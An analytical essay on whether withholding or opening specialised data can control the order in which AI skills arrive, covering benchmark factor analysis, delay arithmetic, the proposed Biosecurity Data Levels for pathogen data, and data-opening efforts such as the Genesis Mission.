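# Data and access bottlenecks on AI skills: can they control which capabilities arrive first?

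## General capability, specialised data and access

AI systems learn skills from data and apply them to the information their users give them. For some subjects, both the data and the information are plentiful. In mathematics, textbooks, papers and problem collections are mostly public, a computer can check many of the answers, and models have improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. But the model cannot tell a foreign minister what is in a diplomatic cable that nobody has shown it, and getting much better at mathematics would not change that.

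Some data and expertise are scarce or secret, including classified cables, records of real negotiations, readings from arms inspections, datasets on dangerous pathogens, and the know-how that laboratory workers gain through practice. If some AI skills need such inputs, the people who hold them may be able to influence the order in which AI skills arrive, which is called *sequencing*. For example, they might withhold weapons design data and open the archives that would help an AI system check compliance with a treaty.

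The main reason to doubt that data and access bottlenecks can control which capabilities arrive first is that AI models that improve at one task tend to improve at most others. If one underlying ability drives all these gains, holding back a dataset may achieve little. The strength of this argument depends on what the statistics behind it measure.

### The general capability factor

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A correlation matrix shows how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks models. A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a correlation matrix for 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same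 category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This gap is small, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as a second maths test would.

Principal component analysis compresses the scores behind such a table. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. Each weighted sum, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be r + (1 − r)/K. That share would be 5% for 20 uncorrelated benchmarks and 100% for 20 perfectly correlated ones.

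Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to the data behind Epoch's own index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The first component, the *general capability factor*, accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, and the larger ones included 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Other teams have found that a single factor accounts for more of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, put the first component at 79.4% across twelve benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor with 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch's figure is probably lower because its benchmarks were more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and because its data had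 more gaps, which the analysts had to fill by estimating from similar models.

Epoch also turns the factor into a yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now computes from 41 benchmarks. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model one number for capability (C) and each benchmark one number for difficulty (D) and one for slope (k). Leaving aside points for lucky guesses, the expected score is an S-curve:

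score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A benchmark distinguishes between models only when their ability is close to its difficulty, because models far below that level score close to zero and models far above it score close to 100%. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models and the rate of change are meaningful. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared. Models without that feature had advanced by 6 points a year.

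### What the scores leave out, and what inflates them

Epoch AI itself describes the one-number assumption as "over-simplified", and adds that benchmarks rarely try to capture the complexity of the real world. A benchmark needs tasks that its makers can give to many models and answers that they can score, so nobody can publish a leaderboard of performance on current intelligence files. Even makers of specialist tests have little reason to cover government work. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks written with 14 specialist data partners, covers chip design, biology, law and eight other fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out government on purpose because they chose the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most.

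Even in ordinary office work, which involves no secrets, models that score highly on the index can fall short of the job's requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. So anyone who says that the general factor will carry over to arms inspection or mediation is extrapolating from tests that measured neither.

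Differences in release date also exaggerate the agreement between tests. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Two unrelated skills would therefore look closely linked if developers had improved both over those six years.

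Researchers can remove the shared trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and keeping only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. When Zhu did this for 96 model configurations, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval around the drop included zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used only 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the trend there lowered the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The data are limited, but both analyses still find a large common factor after accounting for release date.

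Model size may also explain the correlation between skills. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Newer and larger models really are better, but the factor describes models that similar firms built from overlapping data with growing budgets, so we cannot tell from the factor alone why the skills rose together.

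### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and progress on one doesn't improve the others. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each ability in turn, and the scores rise together because spending on all the abilities rises together.

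AI history has examples of both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores barely help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. In both, a rich laboratory with a new model would lead at maths, coding and science. In the deep world this would be because its model has more of the one underlying ability, and in the contingent world because the laboratory paid for all three skills. Psychologists have faced the same ambiguity in human test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and took this as a sign of a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that scores would also correlate if the tests drew on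 overlapping samples of many small abilities. Krakauer extends the dispute to AI, where a shared training corpus could have the same effect as Thomson's overlap.

The limited evidence comes from how models depart from the general factor. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis had positive weights on tests of agents that use a computer, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models sat at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right because the component was only borderline statistically significant.

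The pattern has partly persisted. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, but the gap in maths had shrunk to within a point of the general index for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 and scored 170 in maths, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are real but small, since a three-point gap is under three months of progress at 14 points a year. They also cannot show that one field is moving faster than another, because Epoch AI's method scales every field to the level of the general index, as it warns in *Domain-specific ECI*, its guide to these scores.

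Zhu instead hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional and agent work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors rather than one average raised that to about 81%, but the gain vanished under another family of prediction methods, so it may not be robust. If it is, a single number misses a little, at least among the skills that benchmarks test.

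Training experiments give better evidence of cause, because the researcher changes one thing and measures what else changes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A version of the Qwen model that was also trained on 5,000 coding problems improved at coding, but again not on every task.

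Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs strategies that training made more frequent, and falls if it needs ones that training made less frequent. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that subjects differ in how much they benefit from training on others. A small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a maths test whether it had trained on maths or on one of three other subjects. Science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on their own data.

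Both studies used small models and one late stage of training, so they do not settle what happens in the largest systems, which first go through a far broader stage of training. But they suggest that the answer to "deep or contingent" varies by skill, and that mathematics, which gives the general factor much of its fame, may be unusually easy to improve through training on other things. The skills whose order of arrival is in question could resemble either mathematics or the puzzles. Epoch proposes the right test, finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, but outsiders do not know what models have trained on.

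This matters a lot to anyone who hopes to influence the order in which skills arrive. In a contingent world, developers need data for each skill to make progress on it, so whoever holds the data has leverage. In a deep world that leverage is weak but not zero, because even a single ability that governed everything would not give the model access to a cable it had never seen.

### Where an input can be missing

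An AI system can lack an input during training, lack one during use, or need an answer that has to come from the physical world. These problems have different remedies, controlled by different people.

A *data bottleneck* arises when a model has too little relevant material to learn from in training. A model that has seen few records of how negotiators trade one demand against another may never learn the pattern, even if it is highly capable in general. A developer can collect, generate or buy more material, for instance by paying specialists to write the missing examples. People who hold existing material can also try to keep it out of training. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels take this approach and would sort biological data by how much they could add to dangerous AI capabilities.

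An *access bottleneck* arises during use, when a system has the skill for a task but lacks access to the information, instruments or people it needs. Removing it doesn't require retraining. An official with clearance can paste a classified cable into the model's input, for example, but this helps only in that conversation, and the next cable has to be supplied in the same way. Greater intelligence helps only a little, by letting the system infer more from public traces such as press reports or commercial satellite images, and some facts leave no public trace.

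Feedback from the physical world is slower. A chemist runs a reaction to find out whether it works, and an engineer leaves a sensor in the cold to find out whether it drifts. Some of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, which they gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, so no document contains it. An AI system can propose the next step and read the result, but a person or machine has to carry out the step and wait. The main evidence on how far good advice can replace this experience comes from laboratory trials that compare people with and without AI help.

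A single skill can face all of these bottlenecks. For example, an AI system that looks for undeclared activity at a nuclear site needs reliably labelled past images to train on, current images to analyse, and occasional on-site inspections to check whether it was right. Even if a government opened its whole archive of old images, the system couldn't detect current activity without new ones.

### Substitutes, complements and the length of a delay

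Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, and *complements* if a shortage of either limits the result. What restricting data can achieve depends on whether general capability and specialised data are substitutes or complements.

Suppose first that they are substitutes. Measure a skill in index points, and let it be the sum of general capability and whatever the specialised data add:

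skill = general capability + contribution of the data

If the holder of the data keeps them back, the skill drops by their contribution. General capability goes on rising, however, and after a while it has made up the loss. The delay is therefore

delay = lost score ÷ yearly gain

Restrictions of this kind cause shorter delays when AI improves faster. If the loss were 10 index points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the delay at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured would be 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, it would have been 20 months.

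That division assumes that one point of general capability makes up for one point lost through missing data. If it made up for only half a point, the delay would double to about 17 months. The division also assumes that no other developer has the data and that nobody leaks them or makes a passable copy. The loss must be in index points, whereas experiments usually report percentages on a test, so the S-curve is used to convert them. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.085 per point, a fall from 70% to 50% corresponds to 10 index points, and a fall from 99% to 97% corresponds to about 13. A small loss near the top of a test can therefore mean a longer delay than a much larger loss in the middle.

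Now suppose that the inputs are complements. The scarcer one sets the level:

skill = the lower of general capability and the level that the data allow

Once data are the lower of the two limits, further gains in general capability add nothing, whether they come at 6 points a year or at 60. This limit lasts until somebody obtains the data, and when that happens depends on archives, spies, laws and laboratories rather than on AI progress. The unseen cable is close to a pure example of this.

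Most skills probably lie between these extremes, where the effect of a restriction depends on how much skill the dangerous task requires. If general capability can win back only 6 of the 10 lost points, a task that needs just those 6 comes within reach about five months late, but one that needs all 10 stays out of reach until the data arrive. People with different tasks in mind could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same restriction merely delays a dangerous capability or blocks it.

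To change which skill arrives first, a policy has to delay the dangerous skill more than the cooperative one, by a margin larger than the dangerous skill's head start. For example, AI might be on course to become useful for designing a weapon six months before it becomes useful for verifying a treaty against that weapon. A restriction that delays the weapons skill by 8.6 months and doesn't affect verification would reverse the order, with 2.6 months to spare. If the restriction also delays verification by four months, because inspectors would have trained their systems on some of the same data, the weapons skill loses only 4.6 months of its lead and still arrives first.

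Conversely, newly opened data that add 10 points to verification would bring it forward by the same 8.6 months if the inputs are substitutes, and might make it possible immediately if they are complements. A slowdown in AI as a whole would delay both skills without changing their order if both depend on general capability alone.

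## The case for withholding data behind dangerous skills

The most detailed plan for delaying a dangerous AI skill by controlling its data comes from biology. It concerns the ability to design viruses that spread more easily between people, kill more of those they infect or evade vaccines. The legal scholar Doni Bloomfield, the physician Jassi Pannu and their co-authors think that AI models need an unusual class of data to learn this skill, and that governments can still decide who gets most of that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical and legal details.

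The plan grew out of a summit in February 2025 that marked the 50th anniversary of a conference at Asilomar, California. The 1975 conference produced the statement on which the United States modelled its safety rules for genetic engineering. After the 2025 summit, scientists spent three months drafting and endorsing recommendations that they called entreaties. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, 27 won the support of at least 10% of attendees. The entreaty on AI, which Bromberg describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, lists tiered access among the possible safeguards and warns that many of them are still undeveloped or poorly tested.

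More than 100 researchers endorsed that appeal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that they endorsed Bloomfield and Pannu's later framework, but the *Science* paper describes its proposal as an expansion of the appeal's general call for data controls. So there is broad support for controlling some data, but much less evidence of support for any particular set of rules.

The plan targets specialist models trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences. Pannu told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern. Data controls could delay the danger that specialist models let experts do something new, but not the danger that a chatbot helps a novice do what experts can already do.

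### Why control the data

The argument has four premises: the dangerous skill depends on a narrow class of data, those data are costly to recreate, much of the material does not exist yet or is not public, and computing power and code are already too widespread to control.

Most biological data are sequences, which record the order of the units in DNA or a protein. *Functional data* link a sequence to what it does. For example, researchers might disable a virus's genes one by one and record how its behaviour changes. Pannu explained in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that sequences are observational, while functional data give some insight into causes. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that genetic information alone is a poor guide to how infectious or deadly a virus will be. Members of the group had already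 suggested in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that models might struggle with the most worrying tasks if they lacked good data on pathogens' characteristics.

The evidence for this premise is suggestive but indirect. Two well-known models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for DNA, did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left viral sequences out of training. These results support the view that models need data on viruses to do well on viruses, but they are weaker evidence that functional data are the crucial kind.

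The two kinds of data differ more clearly in how hard they are to produce. Sequencing has become so cheap that GenBank, a public database, holds more than 40 petabytes of sequence data, according to Pannu. Working out the structure of a protein could once take a student's whole doctorate, and the world's main collection of such structures would fit on a thumb drive. Functional data on dangerous viruses are also slow to produce, because they require a laboratory and skilled staff.

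A government could pay for such a laboratory, so the premise holds only for some adversaries. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that states are not the main worry, because nobody can aim a pandemic virus, and to protect its own people, a state would have to vaccinate them all in secret. She is more concerned about terrorist groups and lone actors, who could download a dataset but not make one. She thinks even minor barriers would hinder them, since they can often get the data anonymously now.

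The proposed controls would apply only to new data. The plan's supporters accept that nobody can recall the great deal of data already online. Pannu calls scrubbing the internet a Herculean effort that is probably not worth making, and Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the Asilomar statement, adds that trying could harm public health systems that rely on the data. Supporters argue that controls can still help because most of the data needed to train future biological models do not exist yet. Large projects to generate them are under way, including the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on large scientific datasets. Limiting the controls to new data is sensible, but it means they cannot remove any skill that a model could learn from what is already public. Their value therefore depends on how much better the new datasets are than the old ones.

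Pannu describes two bird flu experiments from 2012 in which researchers made the virus spread more easily between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans. The journals alerted the US government when the manuscripts arrived, and officials had to decide what to do about results that already existed. The new plan would have scientists and regulators make that decision before anyone collects the data.

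*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Biologists habitually share their models, and Pannu's group concluded that trying to restrict access to the models would probably be intractable.

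Evo 2 shows why the group would not leave the matter to developers either. Its developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had added such data back and posted the resulting model online, according to Rice University. The user could do this because the data were still public.

Computing power fits the premise less well than code does. Pannu notes that a single research group can train many specialised design tools, but the largest biological models need more data and computing power and usually come from bigger organisations. A small group would struggle to build Evo 2 from scratch. But if it can download the finished model and train it a little further, the missing data may be its only obstacle.

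Pannu sorts defences against pandemics into "delay", "deter", "detect" and "defend", and puts data controls under "delay". If the four premises are true, the data is a complement to general capability in the delay calculation above, so a better model would still lack the dangerous skill without functional data.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) rank data by the danger of what a model could learn from it, and each level adds controls to those of the level below. The name echoes the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling physical samples, but the two scales do not correspond.

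| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | A vetted account, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity and a physical security key |
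| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, deadly or able to resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secured facility |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance, and the closest monitoring |

Some of the controls are borrowed from cybersecurity. Software would look for odd behaviour, such as a surge of downloads in the week before a scientist leaves a job. Watermarks would let officials trace a leaked dataset to its source, and decoy records would raise an alarm when an intruder opened them. Not all of these tools are ready. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that it is difficult to keep a watermark intact through editing and laboratory work, and that it may be impossible to keep data hidden over time from the people who work on them.

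When a podcast host suggested that 99% of data would fall in BDL-0, Pannu called it "a pretty good guess" but said that nobody has the numbers. She thinks the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, many of which probably limit access already. In her congressional testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) described the target as a "narrow band" of new and sensitive pathogen data, such as comprehensive maps from a pandemic pathogen's genes to its traits.

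That description fits BDL-3 and BDL-4 much better than BDL-1. As written, BDL-1, the first restricted level, includes ordinary sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, which many laboratories with no interest in pandemics produce. An account with a download limit is a light burden, but it is still a change for fields used to unrestricted access.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't predict greater virulence, for example, but can still make related useful predictions, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. To be safe, a developer would have to exclude large swaths of data, which would hinder research.

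Half of this objection does not apply to the BDL plan, because vaccine researchers with approval could still train on the data. But somebody must still decide which data belong in each level, and the draft definitions are loose, referring to data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a given skill. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy on risky research for using the same phrase, because it leaves scientists guessing. They present their levels as hypotheses to test, and want experts to replace them with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

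### How a trusted research environment works

For the two highest levels, scientists would use the data without holding a copy. They would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secured computing facility where approved users run their code on the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way through OpenSAFELY, a British platform set up in 2020 that lets them analyse health records without seeing any individual's file. Pannu puts its coverage at 95% of the UK population.

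Suppose a university team wants to train a model to predict which new strains of a virus an existing vaccine would fail to stop. The team and its university first apply for access, prove who they are and sign an agreement that limits use of the data to a stated purpose. Team members may also have to take a biosecurity course. The facility then prepares only the variables the project needs, where possible as numerical summaries rather than raw sequences.

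The team writes and submits its code, which runs on an isolated machine that accepts no incoming internet connections and allows only approved software. The facility logs each job and keeps the results inside until a reviewer has checked them. The reviewer might release a table of error rates or a summary of the findings, but would hold back dangerous sequences or instructions.

The trained model is the hardest output to deal with because its weights, the numbers it learned, contain the skill and can be copied elsewhere. Researchers can sometimes extract training data from a model as well. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data and require safety tests before other models are exported. Pannu similarly argues that if a team trained a model on BDL-4 data and then posted the model online, the controls on the data would have achieved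 nothing.

None of the existing facilities has done this for large-scale AI training. The National Academies report concludes that All of Us, an American health database, may be a poor template for AI training data because users can build a model inside the platform but cannot take it out. That is a fair complaint for most biology, but keeping the model inside is the purpose of the rule for the small set of data at issue here. Vaccine developers would, however, have to do more of their work inside the facility.

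### Who would decide, and at what cost

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules and revisit them regularly. Scientists would classify the data they expect from an experiment before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board, and a local or regional committee would check the decision by a fixed deadline. The Board or a part of it would review the most worrying types of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body.

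Each of these features addresses a past failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, screens requests for human genetic data through its own committees. Their reviews can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions looked arbitrary and were hard or impossible to appeal. NIH rules also bind only institutions that take its money, so they don't cover privately funded laboratories. The Board's rules would bind everyone, and the Board would not fund the research.

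Foreign laboratories would remain outside US law. In the podcast discussion *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) base the case for American leadership on the claim that most data in the high levels come from the United States. If so, the United States could do a lot alone for now. They think that in the long run the plan works only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since a dataset published anywhere is available everywhere.

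Supporters do not deny that these restrictions would do science some harm. The *Science* paper grants that unfettered access has generally served science and society well. Secured facilities with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and small laboratories could not build their own, so the paper calls for Congress to fund a shared platform. The American Medical Informatics Association raised a similar worry about an NIH policy on controlled data, urging the agency to avoid rigid security standards that burden institutions with few resources (AMIA, 2026). Restrictions could also hurt scientists' careers. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that such committees took years to value openly shared software and mostly would not give the same credit for a tool released under managed access. A scientist with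 a restricted dataset would presumably face the same problem.

Supporters weigh two gains against this. First, shared facilities would gather scattered datasets in one place and a common format, which AI researchers want anyway. Judd (2026) argues that federal managed-access infrastructure "makes opening data safe", because AI can now combine records across repositories in ways the old system was never designed to handle. Second, if the data needed to retrain a model for harm were controlled, developers would have less reason to keep the model itself secret, so a small loss of openness in data could protect a larger amount of openness in models.

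Congress has so far taken up the less restrictive part of the idea. The Web of Biological Data Act would create a national data resource under the Department of Energy. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a way to give US researchers easier access to data, but the Senate text also includes tiered security and access controls. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction in June 2026. The bill could provide somewhere to keep sensitive data, but it would not create the Pathogen Data Board.

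### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

A Chinese researcher posted the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020 without asking the government's permission. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were already using such findings to choose vaccine candidates when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that much of this work linked the virus's genes to its traits, so it might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

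The plan does allow exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues say that policymakers should lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, and the *Science* paper suggests that expert panels could grant these exceptions. But in January 2020, a panel that might never have met before would have had to decide without knowing how far the virus would spread. The post otherwise praises the plan, but it says that even modest delays could have slowed vaccines and tests.

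Experience with milder restrictions suggests the worry is real. During the pandemic, many laboratories shared genomes through GISAID, a database whose terms do not let users repost the sequences publicly. UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* quotes the co-director of a rival public database, who argued that this restriction was hampering work on new variants. He had an interest in saying so, and his complaint is not a measure of how much time anyone lost. Still, GISAID's terms were far looser than BDL-3. *Reconciling Data Actionability and Accountability in Global Health Research*, an academic study of the dispute, treats it as part of a wider tension between making data useful and keeping their users accountable.

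Pannu's account of the vaccine both supports and weakens her case. She says designing it on a computer was very fast, while trials, regulation and distribution took far longer. A few days' wait for data would have been a small part of the total, though each day lost at the start might still have delayed everything after it. But the design was fast because scientists had studied the related SARS virus years earlier and knew which protein to target. They did that work between outbreaks, when the outbreak exemption would not apply, so similar research would depend on the secured facilities working well in ordinary years.

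The exemption could be automatic. Data on any newly discovered human virus might stay open until a panel voted to restrict it, so no committee could hold up the first weeks of a response. But if the panel acted late, the data would already have been copied, and there would be no way to get it back.

### If sequences turn out to be enough

Bloomfield and colleagues themselves raise the weakest point in the argument. Their levels assume that a model's skills stay close to the information in its training data, and that functional data are especially important for dangerous skills. Yet several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If large models can generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data, they write, the framework "would require revision". Pannu says the question is open among biologists.

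Some evidence supports withholding data. *ViroBench* (Dong 2026) tested DNA and RNA models on four types of task involving viruses, across 18 scenarios. The models did worse on unfamiliar branches of the viral family tree and on viruses from other periods, and a wider variety of organisms in the training data helped more than a larger model did. This suggests that the models of early 2026 did not extrapolate well, and that data limited them more than size did. But a model released next year could still do better, and the variety that helped was in sequences, which are relatively cheap to collect.

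Revising the plan would also be much harder than moving sequences up a level. The plan works for functional data because few people can produce them and most of the important datasets don't exist yet. Sequences are cheap to produce, thousands of laboratories make them, and petabytes are already public. If sequences are enough to teach a model to design dangerous viruses, the plan's assumptions about cost and novelty both fail, and anyone who wants to delay the skill will have to control something other than data.

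## The case for opening data to speed cooperative skills

A government that cannot prevent AI systems from gaining a dangerous skill may still be able to help them gain a useful one sooner. It could supply data that help an AI system check compliance with a treaty, find terms that two hostile parties would both accept, or spot an outbreak early. Supplying such data takes only one willing holder, whereas controls on dangerous data fail if a single laboratory publishes what the others withhold.

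In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Sandbrink and co-authors turned this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their example was climate policy, which has given preferential support to low-emission technologies as substitutes for riskier ones. They proposed treating other risks the same way, by changing the relative timing of technologies rather than trying to make each one safe on its own.

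The principle only works if somebody can foresee which technology will reduce which risk, and can then speed up or delay its arrival. The effect of a solar panel is fairly easy to foresee because it does one thing, but the effect of an AI model that can find the gaps in an inspection scheme is harder to foresee because both inspectors and cheats would want to use it.

### What people could advance ahead of general progress

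*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to particular AI tools. It favours those that help people foresee problems, coordinate, or deal with specific dangers such as pandemics. The coordination tools include negotiation assistants and automated treaty verification. For instance, both sides might accept an AI arms inspector if they trusted it not to leak what it saw.

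Forethought's first proposal is to collect better data. Developers need examples of a task done well, but for many useful tasks nobody has kept any. Published papers leave out most of the intermediate work, so researchers could save their notes and conversations for future training. Someone who wants AI to help leaders avoid serious mistakes could compile a dataset of known errors.

Developers also need a way to grade models on cooperative skills. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who wins. Negotiation has no such rules for judging whether someone got a good deal, so somebody has to write a scoring scheme. Developers can then use it to train models as well as test them, and they may compete to top the rankings. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes help more than collecting data directly.

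Some of its other proposals don't require changing the model. Engineers can build *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. AI companies can set aside computing power for a neglected use. Some users won't use a tool without strong privacy protections, so a lack of secure deployment can be the main obstacle. A foreign ministry, for example, might gain more from a system it trusts with confidential papers than from a more capable system it doesn't trust.

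### How much time this could buy

Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Intervening may bring the most obviously profitable ones forward by only a few weeks or months, but tools that are less profitable, harder to imagine or blocked by something else might arrive many months or even years sooner. These estimates rest on judgement. The longer one seems plausible for treaty verification, which has very few potential customers.

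Forethought argues that even a few months might matter, because AI is improving so fast that a short delay can mean a large difference in capability, and because a small boost could put a protective skill ahead of the danger it addresses. Opening and withholding data can also work together. If a weapons skill has a six-month head start on verification, neither bringing verification forward by four months nor delaying the weapons skill by four months is enough alone, but doing both puts verification two months ahead.

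However, fast progress also shortens a dataset's lead in time. Where general capability can substitute for data, a dataset worth 10 index points gains 8.6 months at the current pace, but would gain only 4.3 if AI improved twice as fast. The lead in points would be the same, which may be all that matters when one AI system is defending against another. But a treaty body that needs six months to approve a new tool would be too slow to use a 4.3-month lead.

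The data must also be ready in time. In the same simple model:

time gained = the smaller of (data's contribution ÷ yearly gain) and (time until general models manage alone − time to prepare the data)

If general models would acquire the skill unaided in 18 months, a 10-point dataset that is ready in six months brings the skill forward by the full 8.6 months. If the dataset takes 15 months to prepare, it brings the skill forward by three months, and after 18 months it makes no difference. The second limit disappears when the data are a true complement, because general models would never acquire the skill without them. Opening the data would then bring the skill forward by however long they would otherwise have stayed closed.

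### The Genesis Mission

The clearest case of a state opening its scientific data to AI training is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that uses them to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

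The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* lists experimental results, simulations and operating records among the material. Some of it comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile.

"Opening" here mostly means sharing with vetted partners. The order calls for strict checks on outside users, who must comply with rules on classification, privacy and exports. Grisham (2026) explains in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* that the laboratories and other sites keep their own data and decide who may use them, while a shared catalogue lists what exists. Grisham, who co-leads the data team, lists several unsolved problems, including agreements with universities and companies, access by AI agents as opposed to people, and "mosaic effects", in which harmless datasets reveal something sensitive when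 combined.

About 15 federal agencies have joined the Genesis Mission and committed more than $5 billion, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, much of it in computing power and access to their models, and a consortium has grown to around 70 organisations.

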